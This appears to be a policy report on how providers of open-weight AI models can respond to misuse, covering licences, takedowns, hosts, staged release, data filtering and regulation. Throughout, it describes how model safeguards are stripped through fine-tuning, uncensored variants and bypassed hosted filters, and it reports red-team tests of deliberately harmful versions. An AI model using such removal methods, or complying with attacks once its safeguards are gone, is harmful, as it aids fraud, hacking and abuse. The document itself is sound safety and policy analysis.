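These figures count the models available, not how often people misused them, although the 11,598 language models had about 179 million downloads in total. The definitions also vary. About three-quarters of the models Wang and colleagues found were for sexual or nude images, many of which would be legal, and 38% were for infringing intellectual property. 10a Labs relied on an AI classifier and did not check its results against human judgments.

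The deepfake figures are the most worrying, because the purpose is usually clear from the model's name. Hawkins and colleagues labelled about 2,000 deepfake models by hand and found that 96% depicted women. One person described as a celebrity on Civitai had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The purpose of an uncensored language model is harder to judge. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models. It classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious and considered the rest usable for both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, a security engineer or a novelist may want a model that answers every question about an attack.

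People are also publishing uncensored models faster. Before November 2025, they published about 89 original models a month. A free tool then automated much of the work, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. If a provider spends a week getting one altered version taken down, several more may have appeared by then.

### What the licence allows the provider to do

The provider's legal position depends first on the licence it chose. A true open-source licence lets people use the model for any purpose. Apache 2.0, the licence OpenAI chose for its gpt-oss models, describes its copyright permission as perpetual and irrevocable. Using the model for fraud may be a crime, but it does not breach this licence. The provider can put different terms on its next version, but everyone who has the old version keeps their rights under the old licence.

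Meta's Llama licences incorporate an acceptable use policy that forbids purposes such as fraud and violence. Under the Llama 2 licence, Meta may end the rights of a user who breaks the terms, and that user must then delete the model and stop using it. Meta can use this clause only against a particular user who broke the terms, so it cannot end everyone's rights in response to misuse by some. It also has to identify that user, which it usually can't do when the user runs a private copy.

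Restrictions of this kind are common. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) found 127 distinct restrictions in the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which published the weights of their main models. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face used the Llama 2 licence. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences with use policies covered a growing share of downloads, while the share under unrestricted licences fell.

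The restrictions would probably not hold up in court. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that American law probably gives nobody copyright in model weights. Copyright requires a human author, and an automated process sets the weights. Copyright also does not protect purely functional things, and weights are in effect the procedure a computer follows to turn a request into an answer. If there is no copyright, people who obtain a copy of the weights do not need the provider's permission to use it, so withdrawing permission does not make them infringers.

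Even if courts recognised copyright in weights, the wording of the licence would matter. American law distinguishes conditions, which limit the permission, from covenants, which are promises about how the user will behave. Breaking a condition can be copyright infringement, but breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract. A term such as "You may copy this model only if you include the licence" looks like a condition, while "You will not use this model for fraud" looks more like a covenant because it has little to do with copying.

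A provider may also struggle to win a claim for breach of contract. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who gets a modified copy from another site may never have seen the terms. Tse and colleagues note that use restrictions often disappear when people upload modified versions. Some American courts also refuse to enforce a contract term that forbids copying material that copyright law leaves free to copy. And if someone uses the model to defraud a pensioner, the provider may have no loss of its own to claim.

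As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model creator that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms, despite clear evidence of misuse. They doubt that cost was the main reason, since some of these companies are among the largest in the world. San Francisco's City Attorney, by contrast, sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make intimate images without consent. That suit, filed in August 2024, relied on California's unfair competition law and did not depend on any licence.

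A provider has fewer legal grounds to sue over misuse of an open-weight model than of a hosted one. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that it accused of using stolen customer keys to bypass the safeguards on its hosted AI service. Microsoft could rely on laws against breaking into computers, but those laws are of little help against someone running a copy of an open-weight model on their own machine.

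Weak enforcement has some advantages. Henderson and Lemley point out that the same terms can deter honest research and stop competitors from building on a model. They would rather have harmful uses of AI defined by statute than by each company.

Ending a licence is still worth trying against an identifiable business with assets. If a surveillance company builds a Llama model into its product in breach of the use policy, its customers and insurers may not want to rely on the product once Meta says the company has no right to use the model, even if a court might eventually disagree. An anonymous fraud gang doesn't face this pressure because it has no such customers or insurers.

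### Licences that could be revoked

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large providers to build hidden labels into AI-generated content. If a provider learns that a licensee has altered the system so that it can no longer add the labels, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. This rule works only if the licence can be revoked, which fits a licence with a use policy but is hard to reconcile with Apache 2.0. The rule concerns missing labels rather than fraud or abuse.

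Gagnon and colleagues propose a new family of "Modifiable" licences, under which a provider could require everyone to move to a newer version, add a restriction on use, or revoke the licence. The provider would have to act in good faith, treat all users alike and give them time to adapt. Their example is a model designed to prevent accidents at work by analysing how people walk. If the developer learned that others were using it for mass surveillance, it could forbid that use after 30 days.

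Such a licence would give careful companies a clear instruction to stop or update, which an ordinary open-source licence can't. But it would probably make them warier of building on the model, since the terms might change later. The proposal acknowledges that a revocation would be unlikely to reach every later user through the licence files alone. The licence would also depend on the weights containing something that can be licensed.

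### Taking down the official download

A provider can remove its own download within minutes. People can then no longer get the model from the most trusted source, and some companies will take the removal as a warning to stop using it. Removal helps most in the first hours after release, before many copies exist. After a year, someone intent on misuse will find another copy with a quick search, and a university that wants to check a published experiment will lose its source for the authentic version. Some lawful users will then turn to unofficial copies, which may have weaker safeguards.

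If the problem is one harmful variant that someone else has published, the provider has to ask the site hosting it to take it down, because removing the original model would leave the variant available.

### Asking hosting sites to remove harmful variants

Copyright notices are of limited use for getting copies of a model taken down. In 2023 Meta sent notices to sites that hosted unofficial copies of its first Llama model, but it eventually gave up as copies spread and people began to contest the notices. A hosting site's own rules are usually a better basis for a request, because the site can remove a model that breaks them whether or not anyone owns copyright in it.

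Sites apply those rules unevenly. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or to write malicious code. In early October 2026, it removed a version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. A month later, Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that another altered GLM-5.3 from the same uploader was still available, as were other people's models openly marketed for attacks. In July, more than 6,500 models on the site carried tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards.

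Removing a safeguard doesn't prove a malicious purpose, so Hugging Face can reasonably treat a model advertised for ransomware differently from one that merely answers every question. But this distinction doesn't explain why it removed one model marketed for attacks and left others. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about this.

The same gap between rules and practice exists for image models. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that a European watchdog tested nine of the top image tools on Hugging Face, and seven would undress a woman in response to a plain request. Only 3% of tools had any moderation. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that about 17% of the uncensored language models it found carried the site's "not for all audiences" label, which warns visitors but leaves the model available.

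Removal is also difficult because other people repackage popular models into smaller files that run on ordinary computers. 10a Labs counted an average of 2.4 repackaged copies for each original, but models from the best-known makers have far more. One maker had published 192 originals, which other people had turned into about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each. If a site deletes one of those originals, its copies remain under other accounts, some of them on other sites.

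At least 1,055 accounts made uncensored models, however, and just three of them produced 52% of the repackaged copies. A site would remove more copies by acting against those three than by pursuing hundreds of small producers. Many of the models would still be available elsewhere, and someone else could take over the repackaging. One of the three accounts, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs says that copies of the account's models persist elsewhere but does not say how many.

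### What happened after Civitai changed its rules

The clearest test of removal so far came in April 2025, when Civitai tightened its content rules. The next day, large numbers of models appeared on another site, CivArchive. Wang and colleagues found that CivArchive publishes no content policy, and that about 12% of the harmful models in their study remained available there after the original site had banned them. CivArchive mostly links to files stored elsewhere, and those links work only while another site keeps the file. A provider trying to remove a model should therefore look for the site that stores it as well as the page that lists it.

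In May, Civitai went further and banned all models designed to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited new laws and pressure from payment processors. Users then organised to save the banned models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face that July. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) notes that these models broke Hugging Face's rules too.

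Those 5,000 models are only about 15% of the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai at the end of 2024. A year after the ban, Wang and colleagues found 935 models advertised for depicting real people across eight sites. They searched by keyword and would have missed many models that Civitai's old "Celebrity" tag made easy to count. The real fall was therefore smaller than the difference between the two papers' counts, but the ban probably still made these models much harder to find.

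Civitai's changes do not seem to have reduced the making and sharing of deepfakes. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found no evidence of an overall slowdown around the time of those changes, the passage of the US Take It Down Act and the closure of MrDeepfakes, a large deepfake pornography site. Activity moved to other sites, and on one of them it had begun to rise in March, before the Act passed. These events came so close together that it is hard to tell what effect Civitai's rules had on their own.

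People had downloaded deepfake models from Civitai almost 15 million times before the site banned them, and each copy can make any number of images. Removing a model therefore mainly affects newcomers and people who want a model of someone new, so the benefits may take years to appear. Removal works best against a variant that has just come out.

A site can also keep out a category of model by checking uploads before anyone can download them. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there designed to make photorealistic images of children. But one site's checks do not protect the others, and across all eight sites Wang and colleagues later found 1,105 models advertised for sexual content involving minors, a category that may include drawings.

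The original provider can help by looking for variants itself. Wang and colleagues found that some uploaders disguise their keywords to avoid moderation, so a search for the model's name can miss variants. Technical methods can sometimes show which model a variant came from or detect a hidden mark in its weights. Tse and colleagues warn that people can defeat both methods with some effort.

### Asking companies that run the model to block users

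Some control over an open-weight model is still possible after release. Because the largest models need expensive machines, many people pay a third-party host to run them and send it requests over the internet. Such a host can take almost all the measures available to a hosted provider, including banning accounts. It can also replace an old version with a safer one for all its customers at once.

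The original provider rarely knows which of a host's customers are misusing the model, but it can tell hosts what pattern of misuse to look for. If it learns that criminals are using the model to write a certain kind of ransomware, it can send each host test cases for its filters and ask the host to search recent traffic. Klyman notes that developers' contracts with companies that distribute their models often include use restrictions, which may give the provider a right to require these steps. The provider can only request them from a host that downloaded the model under Apache 2.0.

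The share of open-weight use that goes through these hosts is unknown, because each host can count its own requests but private copies leave no record. It is probably high for the largest models and much lower for small ones. About 41% of the models in 10a Labs' data had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on many home computers.

Applications built on uncensored models seem to rely heavily on private copies. In 10a Labs' sample, 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Under 5% used Venice.ai, a commercial host that sells access to uncensored models, or the model Venice.ai had commissioned. Instructions on GitHub don't show how many people use each application, but they suggest that someone looking for an unrestricted model will often run it at home.

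Venice.ai also shows why hosts may not act on a provider's request. It advertises its lack of restrictions as a selling point. Wang and colleagues found two companies that offered 3,930 of the harmful image models through an API. A provider that asked either company to ban users for making sexual images might be asking it to give up much of its business. Some misusers avoid such hosts too, by renting a machine from a cloud company and running the model there themselves. The cloud company knows who is paying but usually doesn't read the requests sent to the model.

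Suppose 1,000 people use an open-weight model for fraud, 600 through cooperative hosts and 400 on private copies. The hosts ban 480 of their 600, and a quarter of those banned download their own copy. The hosts see misuse fall by 80%, from 600 people to 120. But 640 people are still using the model for fraud, so the total has fallen by 36%. That is a substantial reduction, but the hosts' figures would make it look more than twice as large. The people missing from those figures would mainly be those most determined to continue.

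### Releasing a safer version

Tse and colleagues point out that updates to open-weight models work only if users choose to install them. A fraudster who is happy with the old version has no reason to update. A new version with better safeguards therefore helps most when lawful users are at risk too. For example, if a flaw lets attackers trick the model into revealing a hospital's records, the hospital will want the fix.

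The provider should replace the old version with the new one on its own page and tell hosts and large users what has changed. Asking the main hosts whether they still offer the old version is more useful than counting downloads, which won't show whether the repair has worked. The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes takes these limits into account by requiring only correction that is reasonable given how the provider released the system.

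### Warning defenders

When the provider can't stop misuse, it can warn potential victims so they can protect themselves. A warning is also the only measure in this section that protects them against attackers who have private copies of the model.

Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 wrote a working attack in 12% of attempts when Anthropic tested it on known weaknesses in web browsers. Browser makers have often already published fixes for known weaknesses. If companies install them promptly, the attacks fail no matter whose computer the model runs on. A useful warning would therefore name the affected software and explain how urgent the update is, without publishing the attack.

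One advantage of open weights for defenders is that a bank or security company can run the model on its own systems to see what an attacker could do with it, without asking the provider for access. Smaller organisations may not have the staff for this, so the provider should do some of the testing itself and share the results.

The provider also needs a way to learn about misuse it cannot see. Tse and colleagues suggest watching public variants of its model, studying abuse of comparable hosted models and sharing early warnings with other companies.

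### Holding back the next release

The provider still fully controls only its next release. It can offer the new model only as a hosted service, publish the weights later or not publish them at all. People who misuse the current model then have to keep using it while defences improve. How much this helps depends on what other developers release. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If a competitor is about to publish an equally capable model, holding back may gain only a few months. It also means that lawful users who need to run a model privately have to wait or go elsewhere.

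A provider can also release a model in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.3 and co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, first gave the model to vetted security partners because it could be misused. It then widened access through an API and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave the partners time to study the model before attackers could download it. The altered version marketed for cyberattacks was on Hugging Face by early October, less than two months after Z.AI issued its release statement on 14 August.

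## Why open-weight duties fall mainly before release

A provider can do little to correct a model once it has published the weights. But it chose to give up that ability when it could foresee that some people would misuse the model. If the law excused the provider on this ground, any provider could easily escape the duty to correct by publishing its weights, while competitors with hosted models would remain bound. The duty to correct therefore becomes a duty to take care before release, while the provider can still change the model or keep it private.

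A hosted provider can fix a weakness it discovers after launch, but an open-weight provider has to assume that any weakness it misses will last as long as people use the model. The open-weight provider must therefore take care mainly before release, though this does not imply that it should never publish.

### How much a late correction prevents

Suppose misuse of a model causes 10 units of harm a month for 24 months, after which people move on to newer models. Without correction, the total harm is 240 units. A hosted provider detects the misuse after two months and takes another month to fix it, cutting the monthly harm by 80%. An open-weight provider relies on outside reports, so it learns of the misuse after six months. It acts within a month, mainly by asking third-party hosts for help, and cuts the monthly harm by 10%.

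| | Hosted | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Harm before the correction | 3 months × 10 = 30 | 7 months × 10 = 70 |
| Harm after the correction | 21 months × 2 = 42 | 17 months × 9 = 153 |
| Total harm | 72 | 223 |
| Harm prevented, out of 240 | 168 | 17 |
| Harm prevented if 80% of it moves to other models | 34 | 3 |

The difference comes mostly from how much misuse each provider can stop, and much less from how fast it acts. If the open-weight provider acted as quickly as the hosted one, it would prevent 21 units of misuse instead of 17. If it stayed slow but could stop 80% of the misuse instead of 10%, it would prevent 136. The 10% is a guess, and a provider whose model runs mostly on cooperative hosts could stop more. In the earlier fraud example, bans by such hosts cut misuse by 36%. The same cut here would prevent 61 units.

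A safeguard built in before release works for all 24 months. One that prevented only 8% of misuse would save 19 units, slightly more than the open-weight provider would save through all its efforts after release.

The last row of the table allows for substitution, which happens when people who can't misuse one model switch to another. The rate is hard to measure, but it is probably high for phishing emails, which almost any model can write, and lower for abilities that only a few models have.

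Open-weight releases can also raise the substitution rate for other providers, because people banned from hosted services can switch to the released model. If a release raised the hosted provider's rate from 50% to 80%, the harm that provider prevents would fall from 84 units to 34. That loss of 50 units is about three times the harm that the open-weight provider's own correction prevents, even before accounting for substitution.

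### Testing a deliberately harmful version

If a provider tests only the version it plans to publish, its results will partly reflect refusals that others can remove. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI, their employer, released it. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

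The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, while the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology, with specialist data and a web browser, and another for hacking, with 264 puzzles from security competitions.

OpenAI's researchers compared the results with those of o3, a hosted model that the company had rated below "High" risk. In biology, High means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The biology version scored one point above o3 on one of four internal tests and below it on the others. It answered written questions well but was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The hacking version improved slightly at most, and no model completed an attack on the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b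 Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either area.

This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but it shows only what one team could do in the summer of 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their software tools basic. The weights will still be available when attackers have better tools, so a provider should leave a wide margin between the test results and its danger level.

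Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used a similar test in July 2026 for its Inkling models. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that versions trained to comply with harmful requests gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open-weight models. In the training it describes, the company removed refusals but did not try to add dangerous skills, so the test was less demanding than OpenAI's. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release.

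### Marginal risk

Both companies also considered the release's marginal risk, which is the danger it would add to what already existed. The substitution argument applies here too. If 80% of the misuse in the example would have happened with another model anyway, the release adds 48 units of harm instead of 240. Holding back a model that duplicates others would deprive lawful users of it and protect few people.

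Whether an open-weight model seems safe to release depends on which models the provider compares it with. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If that frontier includes hosted models, an open-weight model could match the best of them and still meet this standard. But criminals cannot use a hosted model's abilities as freely as an open-weight model's, so other open-weight models are the better comparison.

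A cheaper model can also add risk, even if it is no more capable. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares models' costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.5, a hosted model, cost $12.50 per task, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could therefore make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

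Small increases in risk also add up. If ten releases in a row are each 3% more dangerous than the best model before them, the last is 34% more dangerous than the starting point, even though every provider truthfully reported a small increase. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well as the increase. If a provider sets a fixed limit in advance, such as meaningful help for a novice making a weapon, a competitor coming close to that limit does not by itself justify crossing it.

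### Filtering dangerous material from the training data

A model is harder to misuse if it never learned dangerous information than if it was trained not to mention it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), first released in August 2025, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Its stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two entries from a list of terms linked to dangerous biology, about 8% of the main training data. A milder filter used a classifier to restore harmless documents in the last stage of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

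The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on one form of a test of weapons-related biology knowledge, and they lost no measurable general ability. An attack using up to 10,000 rounds of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text restored some of the knowledge, but the models stayed well below the unfiltered version. Attackers can undo most earlier safeguards within a few hundred rounds.

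Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool would. No defence they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied information. The models were also small, and the test used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones.

Results on larger models have been weaker. OpenAI roughly halved several biology data sets when training gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect when they compared it with a similarly capable model whose data OpenAI had not cut. Halving the data may be too little, since a fact removed from one document often appears in another.

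In October 2026, Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing hacking-related material from its training text and practice tasks. The model still beat its predecessor on Moonshot's own hacking test, scoring 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

Hacking knowledge may be harder to filter out of training data than dangerous biology. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biology depends on specific laboratory findings, which a model learns from particular documents. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, which customers want the model to do well. A capable model may also work out what the filter removed.

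Kyle O'Brien, a lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, has become more cautious about relying on data filtering. O'Brien (2026) worries that companies treat it as a robust solution and that the paper painted "a too rosy picture". In 2025, O'Brien thought it mattered little if an attacker could supply the missing information, because anyone who had it would gain little from the model. A year later, models could do much of the work themselves, so this reasoning no longer held.

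Filtering also has to happen early. A provider that discovers a dangerous ability in its final tests may have to retrain the model from scratch, so part of its duty of care arises months before release.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Other methods are meant to make safeguards so hard to remove that an attacker might as well train a new model, but none is reliable yet. "Unlearning", for example, is intended to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, but Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. Tse and colleagues cite work in which ten unrelated examples were enough.

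Lawful users may remove these safeguards by accident, for example when a company trains a model further on its own documents. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing when a dangerous topic comes up, and found that it quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia text.

Circuit breaking did help when someone supplied the missing information, which is where filtering fails, so using both is better than relying on either. Anthropic researchers have also tried placing selected abilities in separate modules during training, which a provider could leave out of the published version, but they have shown this only on small models. For now, a provider should treat tamper resistance as an extra obstacle and assume someone will remove it when deciding whether to publish.

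### Releasing in stages

A provider can also learn about a model before releasing its weights, a step it cannot undo. Thinking Machines describes a sequence that starts with hosted access for a limited group, widens to monitored public access and may end with the release of the weights. In the earlier stages, the provider can let vetted defenders fine-tune the model on its own servers, where it can still watch for misuse and withdraw access.

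Waiting to release an open-weight model can be worthwhile. Suppose a model would bring lawful users 15 units of benefit a month for 24 months, with a one in five chance that misuse will cause 100 units of harm a month and otherwise almost none. The expected harm is about 20 units a month, so publishing at once would lead to an average net loss of about 120 units over the 24 months, compared with zero for never publishing.

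Now suppose a three-month hosted trial would reveal whether the model is safe. If the provider publishes only a safe model, the expected gain is 80% of 21 months' benefit, or 252 units. Even if the trial missed the danger half the time, the expected gain would be about 74 units. The trial is valuable because the provider can still publish the weights afterward, and publication cannot be reversed.

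Testing before release helps only if the results can change the decision to release. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), which announced the model's hosted launch that July, promised the weights by 27 July, 11 days after the launch. It said the company was still settling technical details with others who would run the model. Before the weights came out, British and American government institutes tested K3's hacking abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 set a new high for open-weight models and helped develop attacks without objecting. The test was narrow, since NIST, the US standards agency, based its estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Moonshot released the weights on schedule. The 11 days gave defenders a little warning but left almost no time to investigate a worrying result.

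A delay also gives defenders time to fix weaknesses that hosted models have already exposed. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of hosted models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

### The November 2026 framework

Tse and colleagues bring these measures together in a voluntary framework from Z.AI and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise. It covers only open-weight models whose risky abilities approach or match the most advanced available.

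A provider using the framework judges four things: the conditions in which people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it could do after a well-resourced attacker had altered it, and how well society could withstand the harm. A release is too risky when the first three together outweigh the fourth. A model that is too dangerous to release this year might therefore be acceptable next year, once companies have repaired the software it can attack. The framework sets a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones because the provider loses control of an open-weight model after release.

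The provider then places the model in one of three zones:

- Green: the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards or trains the model for harm. The provider can publish the weights.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with further measures. The provider can release the model in stages, restrict it to vetted users or keep it hosted while evaluation continues.
- Red: the model crosses a limit for a danger such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The provider suspends the release.

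After release, the provider has much less to do under the framework. It should monitor the model's effects through whatever feedback it can get, while hosting sites and companies that run the model should take over customer checks and monitoring of use. The provider should repeat the relevant tests when it materially changes its training methods, the model's tools or the form of release. It should also check periodically whether several small increases in risk have added up to a large one.

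If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the framework says the response must move to the wider "ecosystem", because nobody can reverse the release. It does not assign specific tasks or deadlines for that emergency, and it leaves open who is responsible when someone alters a model to cause harm. These gaps are serious, but the framework's focus on the decision to publish makes sense because a provider can do little after release.

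The zone system's main weakness before release is that providers classify their own models. The green zone is a demanding standard if the provider applies it honestly, because it covers maliciously altered versions of the model. But a company eager to release its model could choose mild tests to get the result it wanted.

### Learning from earlier releases and hosted models

A provider that discovers misuse of a published model can apply most of what it learns only to its next model. It should record how quickly someone removed the safeguards, what people used the altered versions for and which hosts agreed to help. For example, after seeing an altered GLM-5.3 marketed for cyberattacks, Z.AI should expect the same to happen to its next model and judge that model by what it can do once its refusals are removed. If Z.AI did not, someone injured by the next model could argue in a negligence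 claim that the misuse was foreseeable.

A record showing little misuse of an earlier model is weaker evidence about the next model's risk than a record showing frequent misuse. Criminals may have ignored the earlier model because it was not good enough, and the next one might be good enough for them to use.

Evidence of misuse on hosted models can fill some of the gaps in that record, since many of the same people will try whatever model is available. It is also useful as a forecast because of the delay that AISI measured. If attackers start getting help from a hosted model in February, an open-weight model may be able to give similar help by the summer. For example, Guru and colleagues found a rise in searches for accounts inside compromised systems. That gives an open-weight provider a reason to test for that skill before its next release, even if nobody has reported such misuse of its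 current model.

Many open-weight providers also host their own model, which gives them more direct evidence of misuse. Monitoring a public launch can show them which harmful requests people make and which ones the model fails to refuse. These records are better for identifying kinds of misuse than for estimating how often it happens, because people with the most to hide may wait until they can download the weights.

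### The case for openness

A pre-release duty based only on misuse would stop almost every release of a capable model, so the benefits of openness have to count too. AISI notes that people can run open-weight models without sending data to the provider, and that the provider cannot later change or withdraw them. This matters to a hospital with confidential records, for example. Direct access to the weights has also let researchers learn how easily refusals can be removed. Thinking Machines adds that the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.

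Open weights also reduce dependence on a few companies and countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI models need. Most governments could not train an advanced model, but many could download a smaller one, run it and adapt it to local languages.

Gomes also argues that restricting open-weight models may make people less safe. Users who lose access may turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools or providers in countries with weaker rules, where nobody can audit what they do. Much of the evidence concerns other restrictions, such as American export controls on chips. In one case, smugglers evaded those controls to move at least $160 million worth of processors. This evidence shows that determined buyers get round controls, but not that a three-month delay in publishing a model would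 make lawful users turn to unsupervised sources. Gomes mainly objects to restrictions without a supervised alternative, and a staged release provides one through hosted access.

Gomes also objects that hosting a model does not by itself make it safe. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, with ten training examples and for less than $0.20. Hosted providers that offer fine-tuning therefore need to test altered versions too, but they can close the service when they discover the problem.

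Much of the remaining disagreement is over who should bear the burden of proof. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, 25 companies, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed an open letter in July 2026 urging the US Congress not to restrict open models prematurely. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) instead proposes making each step towards openness depend on demonstrated safety.

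What a provider must do before release should depend on the model. Releasing a model well below the most advanced adds little risk even if it turns out to be a mistake, and Tse and colleagues recommend only simplified evaluation and self-governance for such models. If a model would give criminals an ability they could not get from any other open-weight model, the provider should have to show that publishing it is safe enough, because the provider cannot recall the weights afterward.

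## Policy options and how they compare

Outside China, a provider that knows criminals are using its model for ordinary fraud usually has no statutory duty to act. Lawmakers, companies and researchers have suggested eight kinds of rule that could change this, and most bills combine several. Four questions help compare them. Does the rule reach the people misusing the model, including those with private copies of the model? Does a provider that looks for misuse end up better off than one that doesn't? Can an outsider check compliance? Does the rule favour large firms, which can spread its cost over more customers?

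The answers depend heavily on the case. In the earlier example, 1,000 people use an open-weight model for fraud, 400 of them on private copies. Suppose that of the other 600, 450 use four hosts that act on warnings, and 150 use a fifth host that ignores them. The model is mid-sized, with 30 billion parameters, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this model needed about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

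### A general duty to correct known misuse

China has a duty of this kind, and the EU has one for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material. In *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), Hacker, Engel and Mauer proposed a broader version, which would extend the "notice and action" system in the EU's Digital Services Act to generative AI. Under the Act, anyone can report illegal material to a site that hosts users' content, and the site must decide what to do about it. Under the proposal, people could also report a model's output to the company behind it. Reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations with proven expertise in recognising illegal content, would get priority. In the US, Senate negotiators were working on a draft with a duty of care for AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

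The duty would apply once a provider received a credible report of misuse or discovered it independently. A hosted provider would then have to repair its filters or act against accounts. An open-weight provider would have to repair its official version and warn the companies that host the model. The main advantage of this option is that it could cover fraud as well as biological weapons, and small models as well as large ones.

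Notices work best when the person harmed can see what the model made and knows where it came from. Someone who finds a fake nude of herself in an app's public gallery can report it to the app. But the victim of a phishing email can't tell from the email which model wrote it, so most notices about fraud would have to come from investigators.

Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that obligations should reflect "an actor's actual knowledge and control" and opposes broad requirements for developers to monitor later use. This is a good argument against making an open-weight provider responsible for every copy of its model, but a much weaker one against a duty that starts only when the provider learns of misuse and requires only what it can still do.

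The duty does little to encourage providers to look for misuse, because a provider that finds less has less to correct. It could also make models worse for lawful users, because a regulator can fine a company for leaving a fraud method open but not for refusing to help a genuine bank write a customer email. A law could reduce this problem by requiring providers to record how many lawful test requests each new filter refuses. Regulators could check those results along with the log of notices. Small providers would need staff to read the notices, though a proportionate duty would expect less of them than of a company with a billion users.

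### Compulsory reporting of misuse rates

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations told Senate leaders in September that voluntary transparency was not enough and that independent audits should be mandatory. A rule on misuse rates would apply that idea more narrowly, requiring every large hosted provider to report, say twice a year, its estimated misuse rates for fraud, malware and a few other categories, along with the margin of error and the number of active accounts.

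Common definitions will be hard to agree on. California, New York and Illinois have laws on incident reporting by developers of the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the California and New York laws with a federal draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act. The two state laws define a catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident. The federal draft did not, and it didn't require actual harm before an incident became reportable. If legislators define even catastrophic risk differently, they will probably define fraud differently too.

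Social media offers a partial precedent. Meta uses random samples to estimate what share of Facebook views go to content that breaks its rules. In 2022 the accounting firm EY published an assessment of how Meta calculates such figures. The EU now requires online platforms to use a common template for their moderation reports, which must include error rates for automated tools.

A rule that only required providers to report the misuse they detect would penalize those that look hardest for it. Suppose two services each have 10 million accounts and 1,000 fraudsters. If one finds 900 of them and the other finds 300, the service with better detection appears to have three times as much fraud. A regulator could correct for this by secretly running 200 realistic test frauds on each service. If the first catches 180 and the second catches 60, their detection rates are 90% and 30%. Dividing each service's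 reported count by its detection rate gives an estimate of 1,000 fraudsters for both. Publishing the detection rate beside the misuse rate would give both companies a reason to improve.

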